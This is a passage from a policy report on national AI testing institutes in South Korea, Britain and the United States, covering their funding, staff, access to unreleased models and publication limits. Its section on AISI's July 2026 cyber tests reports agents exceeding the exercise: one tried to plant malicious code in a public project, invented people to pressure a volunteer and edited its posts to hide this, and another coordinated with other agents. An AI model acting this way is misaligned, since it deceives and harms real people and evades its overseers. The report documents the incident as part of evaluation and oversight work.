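Housing the institute at ETRI let it start quickly, with experienced researchers and a working administration. It also put AI testers in the same organisation as people who know how to get a document through ISO. But Jeon began his work about four years before the institute existed, so the published document is evidence of ETRI's skill with standards rather than of any benefit from housing the institute there. A red-team standard that drew on the institute's own model testing would be better evidence of that benefit.

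Permanent staff are another possible advantage, and a recent reform has strengthened it. Researchers at Korea's public institutes used to depend on winning outside projects to cover their salaries. The government has abolished that system and now funds salaries more steadily, according to 김 (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중*. This is close to what Intarakumnerd and Goto recommend for institutes that produce public goods. Steadier funding would let an evaluator spend years improving a test that no client had ordered.

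However, the institute has not had enough staff, despite offering secure jobs. The Asia Business Daily linked its early staff shortage to its status as an ETRI affiliate, and noted that Britain's institute reportedly paid staff as much as 200 million won a year. The institute has also remained short of computing power, even with ETRI's laboratories.

Korea's experience also weakens the argument that developers would share unreleased models more readily with a research institute than with a regulator. The Korean institute has no enforcement powers and its director stresses cooperation, yet it had received no models before release. The institute's size may explain this more than its place inside ETRI, since a developer gains little from sharing an unreleased model with six evaluators. Bitkom's view that developers cooperate with testers who have useful expertise fits the Korean case better.

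Other governments have made different choices, as the table shows.

| Country | Where the AI safety institute is | What the host mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | ETRI | develops technology and standards |
| France | a partnership of existing bodies, including the test laboratory LNE and the computing institute Inria | LNE tests and certifies products; Inria does research |
| Canada | the federal industry department, with research through the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR | industrial policy |
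| Japan | the Information-technology Promotion Agency | computer security and digital skills |
| Singapore | the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | university research |
| Australia | the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | industrial policy |

France has the most direct link to product testing, because LNE already does measurement and certification. The French testing laboratory and research institute can also keep separate management, although several bodies then have to agree on who does what. Japan's institute involves companies closely, as Korea's does. Its task force on a testing environment includes NTT and SB Intuitions, which both develop AI, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026).

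ETRI's conflict of roles is not unusual, since Canada and Australia also put their institutes in departments responsible for helping industry grow. Moving the Korean institute into the science ministry would bring it closer to the people who fund the national models. A legal duty to publish its results, with no company veto, would better protect its independence. The institute would also need enough evaluators to produce useful results.

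## Britain's AI Security Institute and its National Physical Laboratory

Britain keeps its AI testers outside its applied research institutes, whereas South Korea put its testers inside one. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a unit of central government, examines frontier models. It has a large budget and early access to models, but it is only three years old and has had to develop many of its methods while testing models. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, works on how to measure AI systems of every kind. It has more than a century of experience in measurement and over 1,000 staff, but very little money for AI.

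### Two bodies in two ministries

Both bodies belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up. According to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* reports that science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). NPL, a public corporation (a business-like body owned by the state), almost certainly went to BIST too, although its *About us* page still listed DSIT as its owner in August.

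Dunlop, who writes for the think tank Institute for Government, calls the break-up a mistake. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and she expects coordination to become harder now that three departments share the work. The break-up also means that the people who test frontier AI models and the people who develop measurement methods answer to different ministries.

The Cabinet Office also leads the civil service's adoption of AI. If AISI found a serious fault in a model that several ministries were about to adopt, its own department would have a reason to play the finding down. South Korea's science ministry has a similar conflict, although it funds the development of models as well as their use. However, AISI is now closer to the prime minister, who can make the rest of the government act on a warning.

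### Money, staff and pay

AISI receives £66 million a year, employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, according to AISI's *About* page. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. It is far larger than the Korean institute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the institute pays less than the private sector, but they credit it with bringing very good technical people into government. It has done this without becoming a separate company, the form several German organisations recommend for Germany's institute. A government willing to be flexible about hiring and pay may not need to set up a separate company.

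AISI has found it harder to keep people. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete was director by September, and by October press reports described Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist in June, as a former chief scientist. The institute's parent department also changed within the same period of about four months, which was a difficult one for the institute.

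### Inspect, reported weaknesses and grants

Inspect, AISI's software for testing AI models, is the clearest example of the institute's work being used elsewhere. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, a model to test and a way of grading the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, provides any tools the test allows, grades the results and records each step. It is open source, so anyone can use and change it for free. Several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In February 2026 AISI also published a guide to using Inspect Scout, a companion tool for analysing the long transcripts that AI agents produce.

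Taxpayers paid for Inspect, and no developer can withhold it. Other evaluators could keep using the code if AISI closed. They would have needed such software anyway, so the gain is probably similar to that from NIST's encryption competition, in that many organisations use one good tool instead of each writing its own. A laboratory that wants to repeat another's test can start from the same code. But badly chosen questions give misleading results in any software. There also appears to be no public count of Inspect's users or of decisions that changed because of a test run on it.

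AISI's tests of unreleased models have also found dozens of vulnerabilities, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, citing the former ministry's annual report. These findings could be the institute's most valuable output. However, there seems to be no public record of how many vulnerabilities developers fixed, how long they took, or whether any of them delayed a release. AISI has good reason not to describe unfixed vulnerabilities, since that could help attackers. But it could publish yearly totals of vulnerabilities reported and fixed without revealing any details an attacker could use.

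AISI has published some of its testing methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tests alignment, meaning whether models reliably behave as their developers intend. The researchers applied the methods to four frontier models, one of them before its release. Other evaluators can criticise or reuse published methods even without access to unreleased models.

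The institute also has more than £15 million for research grants, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects. These grants pay for the early stage of the process, and it is too soon to expect many results in regular use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff have limited time, but it already is one on a modest scale.

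### How AISI lost early access in autumn 2026

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. Leading developers did so for almost three years. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let similar American organisations test the model but had declined to submit it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

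On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. An administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partner countries received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

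This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at hacking may find flaws in a government's computers, and the government would want to repair them before more people can use the model. But if the American review lasts until the day of release, Britain cannot test the model beforehand. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

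It is unclear how much of the decision about Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's own. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted it, although news of the request came more than three weeks after the launch. Anthropic's announcement partly supports this account, since the company said in it that it was working with the US government to give domestic and international partners access as soon as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

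On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position on unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Butcher, the reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days, so it was too late for a pre-release test.

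A request from its own government was enough to stop Anthropic from giving AISI access, apparently without any new law, though the company may have been willing to cooperate. Until then, the obvious worry had been that a company would refuse access because it disliked AISI's findings.

A British law requiring companies to give AISI access to their models would be of limited help. Parliament could ban companies from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had no British sales of the model to lose. If the United States formally banned early sharing, a company would have to break American law or keep its model out of Britain. The British law would be more useful against a company that refused access for its own reasons.

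The reversal allows American developers to share their models with Britain, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) explains. It gives AISI no right to see them, so developers can still refuse, and the White House could repeat its request. British ministers may also become more careful about offending Washington, though Narayan does not seem to have done so, at least at first. The day after the Telegraph's report, he was due to give a speech in London arguing that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. President Trump has said that they should largely regulate themselves.

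### The cyber tests of July 2026

Developers sometimes give AISI versions of their models with protective filters switched off so it can test what a determined attacker could do with them. This makes AISI responsible for something dangerous. In late July 2026, days after the move to the Cabinet Office, AISI lost control of part of a test. It published its account, *Incident Report*, on 4 August.

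The tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. An AI agent must complete a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, by working through many steps without help. To compare a new range with an existing one, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organisations.

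| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a project volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. When others challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

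Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and the runs influenced each other through the shared accounts. AISI also cannot be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible without going outside the exercise, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had stricter network controls in all its other evaluations, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

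The first unsanctioned action took place on 25 July, but AISI noticed nothing until 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had not set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. AISI now plans to add one, to require a specific justification for internet access, and to check that every task has a legitimate solution. It is also reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

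The volunteer who refused the code had never agreed to take part in a British government experiment. Like the people whom face recognition software wrongly identifies, he or she was outside any contract between the tester and the developer. [TEMP]

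## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside NIST

Unlike Britain, the United States put its AI testing center inside its measurement institute, NIST. This should make it easier to turn a successful test of a frontier model into a standard, because the same institute does both. But in 2026 the center lost two directors, stopped publishing its evaluations and had little influence when the government blocked two frontier models.

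### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the unit in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Most documents about the unit call it CAISI.

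Lutnick's new mission for CAISI gave more weight to national security and to AI developed abroad, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended that CAISI bring frontier AI experts into government, develop evaluations and standards, track AI progress in the United States and elsewhere, and share what it learned. These recommendations are not binding.

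The center's testing seems to have changed little when it was renamed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer of 2026, cites two people familiar with the unit who said it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. The center also still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment.

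### What NIST provides and what it lacks

Companies have worked with NIST for more than a century and have had little reason to fear it, since it cannot fine them. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, called it "trusted and impartial" in a letter to Congress that 25 other organisations signed, including a software industry association. According to the letter, many organisations already use NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A new agency would need years to build a similar reputation.

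Being part of NIST also gives CAISI a way to influence standards. The international network of government testers drew heavily on NIST's draft guidance for its first best-practice document. This is the clearest case of American public work on AI testing being used abroad, although the document is not binding.

NIST cannot give CAISI legal power. AI companies do not have to submit their models, and neither they nor other parts of the government have to act on CAISI's findings. Federal pay is another weakness, because NIST has to compete with AI companies for the same researchers. The ordinary pay scale in Washington stops at about $195,000, although special rules let NIST pay senior researchers more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that government should recruit such experts for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI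 would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Temporary posts would help with recruitment but would also mean many evaluators expected to return to the companies whose models they tested.

The unit is also close to the administration. Its head answers to NIST's director, who answers to the commerce secretary. In August 2026 the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, as Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The dispute behind the change concerned the Census Bureau, and there is no sign that anyone has used the new wording against NIST. But NIST is part of the same department, so its scientists may have lost a rule they could cite if an official told them to change a result.

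### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The unit had received the same $10 million in each of the previous two years. IFP also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brings the total to about $15 million a year. Partly because of this loan, published comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer, which includes the loan, puts it at about a sixth.

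| Yearly amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | money from Congress in 2026 |
| $15 million | the same, with half of the loan |
| $20 million | the amount in the House bill on CAISI |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the unit |
| $27 million | the administration's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the tasks in the AI Action Plan |
| about $100 million | estimate by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor |

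IFP arrived at $84 million by estimating how many people each task would need and assuming that each person would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power. Developing evaluations and standards would take the largest share of the full budget, $24.6 million, and monitoring AI and running the evaluations would take another $13.7 million.

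The estimate could be too low for computing. IFP sets this at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million a year, which may not be enough if CAISI has to run many copies of an AI agent for days at a time. The overall estimate could also be too high, because IFP has campaigned for a bigger CAISI and based its figures partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, which might gain from one. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending, but this is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because a test doesn't cost more in a country with a larger budget.

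Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, offered an amendment to raise the funding in his own bill from $20 million to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules that stopped the committee from exceeding $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase.

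The administration could have made CAISI much larger without a new law from Congress. According to IFP, NIST has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and its leaders can move roughly 70% of that money around. The gap between $15 million and $84 million is about 9% of the flexible part. But the administration would have had to take the money from other NIST laboratories, which do the measurement and standards work that makes NIST a useful home for the unit.

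IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects. This would bring in people whom the government cannot afford to hire. It would also let AI developers help fund CAISI, which tests their models, creating a conflict of interest that CAISI has so far avoided by relying on public money.

### How CAISI tests models

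OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the unit since 2024. On 5 May 2026, the unit announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that all major American developers had by then agreed to testing before release.

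NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how CAISI tests AI models. A developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise block. Experts from other agencies may join through a task force on AI and national security, and some tests can take place in classified facilities. CAISI then gives the developer feedback that can be used to improve the model, and it can test the model again after release.

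By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. South Korea's institute has completed a similar number but has never had access to a model before its release. These counts don't show whether developers changed anything because of the evaluations.

The best evidence that they did comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that in September 2025 both companies described about a year of work with the American and British testers. CAISI helped find two unknown security flaws in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers thought other protections made the flaws harmless until researchers showed that an attacker could combine the flaws with a known technique. Anthropic learned of a way around its safeguards so serious that it rebuilt their whole structure instead of patching the fault.

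These accounts come from the companies, which like to be seen cooperating with governments. But the companies had little reason to invent serious faults in their products, and Anthropic's rebuilding was expensive. CAISI's share of the credit is less clear, because the British institute also worked with Anthropic and the accounts don't separate their contributions. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published more recently with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some that the companies could not disclose, but the British institute also has far more money and more than three times the staff.

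CAISI's most prominent publications are about Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The reports compared these models' abilities with those of American models and warned of security weaknesses. Companies could use this information when choosing a model, so the reports are CAISI's closest equivalent to NIST's public face recognition results. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so CAISI did not need an agreement to test them and had no access to lose by criticising them. The results also suited the administration, which wants companies to choose American AI. The reports are therefore weak evidence that CAISI would publish an equally critical report on an American developer.

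### A chemistry test made with Scale AI

CAISI has also developed a test with Scale AI, a private company that builds systems for testing AI. The two signed a joint research agreement in February 2025, and the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, came out in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and experts wrote the questions.

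Most earlier tests asked models for something obviously harmful. DualChem instead asks about chemistry that has both good and bad uses, such as a process that could make either a medicine or a poison. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. When a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

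A high rate of answers is not a fault in itself, because a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to honest chemists. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that developers have not taught their models to consider risk when deciding whether to refuse. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, as NIST does with its photographs.

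There is no evidence yet that a developer has changed a model because of DualChem. Scale also has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Its head of policy said the company could make similar tests in any field the government cared about, which would bring it a lot of business. A small unit could reasonably use outside help of this kind, provided its own staff could tell whether a test was any good.

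### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He left after four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* and Transformer. The department's only explanation was that it had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow unrestricted military use of its models.

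One could reasonably object to appointing Burns, since he would have been testing the models of a company he had just left. But the department did not give this as its reason, and it could have avoided the conflict by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed a technical director because of a political quarrel with his former employer. That would give other researchers at Anthropic a reason not to apply.

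His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for only three weeks, also became acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

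The web page announcing the May agreements stayed up for even less time. By 11 May, six days after the announcement, it was no longer available, and the link later led to CAISI's general site. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded when Reuters asked why. CAISI went on testing, so the agreements apparently remained in force. The reason for removing the page may have been harmless, but the public had been able to see there which companies had agreed to tests and on what general terms.

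### The order of 2 June and the halt to publication

The administration took office opposed to most AI regulation. Anthropic's Mythos changed the debate in the spring of 2026 because it could find security flaws in software very quickly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that in May the White House was considering a formal government role in examining new models before release.

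On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified way to measure how well advanced models can hack. The three would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Lawfare reported in October that the order also called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

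A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Journal's headline linked the move to growing concern about national security. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says the halt was to last until the government had implemented the order, and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials responsible. The Standing is an unsigned news tracker, so it is a weak source for those details. The evidence for the halt itself is much better, because the Associated Press reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research.

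Some secrecy is justified here, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But this does not explain a general halt to publication, since CAISI could have withheld the dangerous details and still published its methods, the model's overall results and whether the developer had fixed the problems. The argument also would not apply to every subject that CAISI tests.

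Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had valuable expertise and asked that CAISI work alongside it. He also asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers could build on it and American companies could use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, others in Congress began asking about the halt. By then, OpenAI had urged the government to give CAISI more money and support.

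Moving the work into classified programmes also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside experts could criticise the candidates for NIST's AES encryption standard, but few will be able to check a classified test of hacking ability. If the NSA withholds results from a developer, the developer cannot fix the faults the tests found, and such fixes are the most useful known result of CAISI's work.

The public can still learn about some of the unit's projects through its partners, as when Scale released DualChem in October. A private company is therefore free to publish when the public institute is not, which is nearly the opposite of what public funding is supposed to achieve.

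### Blocking models that the government had tested

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the latest Mythos model, and Anthropic withdrew both. The department had never used this power before. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

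CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before its withdrawal, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings, while more senior people argued about what to do. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had received a complaint from Amazon about the safety of Anthropic's models, and he and Cairncross disagreed about the government's response, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

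The officials may have known something that CAISI's tests had not covered. Even so, the episode gives developers less reason to cooperate. A company that submits a model for testing usually hopes to learn about problems early and avoid trouble after release. Anthropic apparently did what the government asked and lost the use of its model anyway. If the government had published CAISI's findings, outsiders could at least have judged whether they supported the ban.

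Two former officials told the Associated Press that by autumn the unit's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or alter findings to please the technology industry. Others think the closer connection could bring CAISI more money and influence, and its treatment in June suggests it needs both. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change while the results stay secret.

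### Bills to write the unit into law

CAISI exists because successive administrations have wanted it to, but Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give it a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. The draft of 16 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), keeps the unit in NIST and renames it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would have $20 million a year, could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, and would take part in White House discussions of AI policy.

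The draft would do less for the unit's independence. The commerce secretary would choose the director, and nothing in the text prevents the secretary from dismissing one after four days. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so an administration could impose the same silence through its own appointee. Developers could also veto publication of any information they supplied, much as companies can in South Korea. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

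The law would offer stronger protection if it required the unit to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with an exception for dangerous technical details, or if it gave the director a fixed term. Either change might reduce support for the bill, and even a more modest law would make the unit harder to abolish.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and supervise private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats objected to a provision that would override state AI laws, and their objections nearly ended the bill's chances in this Congress.

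By 4 December, according to Transformer, members of Congress had followed with more ambitious plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models: Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law. For now, the administration is relying on voluntary promises, including the six companies' commitment to hire outside auditors.

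### Testing, standards and enforcement under one roof

H.R. 9363 would separate testing from enforcement. It would give the unit no regulatory power and forbid any government, federal or local, from using what a developer shares with the unit to regulate that developer. This should encourage companies to be open, and it protects NIST's reputation as a body that helps industry. But officials could learn of a serious danger and be unable to use the evidence to regulate the developer. A better rule might protect trade secrets and information about ordinary faults, but let regulators use evidence of imminent threats to the public.

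Putting testers and regulators together would help the regulator understand the evidence, and the government would not have to recruit two teams from a very small pool of experts. The proposed evaluators inside companies could also solve the problem of access, which developers control under voluntary agreements. But regulators may still ignore testers who work alongside them. CAISI was in the same department as the officials who imposed the export controls on Anthropic, yet the controls had little to do with CAISI's results. A law could require a regulator to explain publicly why it had acted against its testers' advice.

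The Commerce Department may be the wrong place for the center. The department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, and a finding that delayed an important American product would conflict with that purpose. Some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with national security, or to the State or Defense Department. The Energy Department would probably be better than NIST for classified tests of dangerous capabilities, but it would be worse for work on public standards. A move would also separate the evaluators from colleagues who know how to get a test method adopted.

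The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators instead. This resembles the common fund that would apply Gujarat's audit reform to AI. Such a body could take over choosing and paying private evaluators while NIST continued to develop test methods. Developers would still need a legal reason to take part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 10 June for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June.
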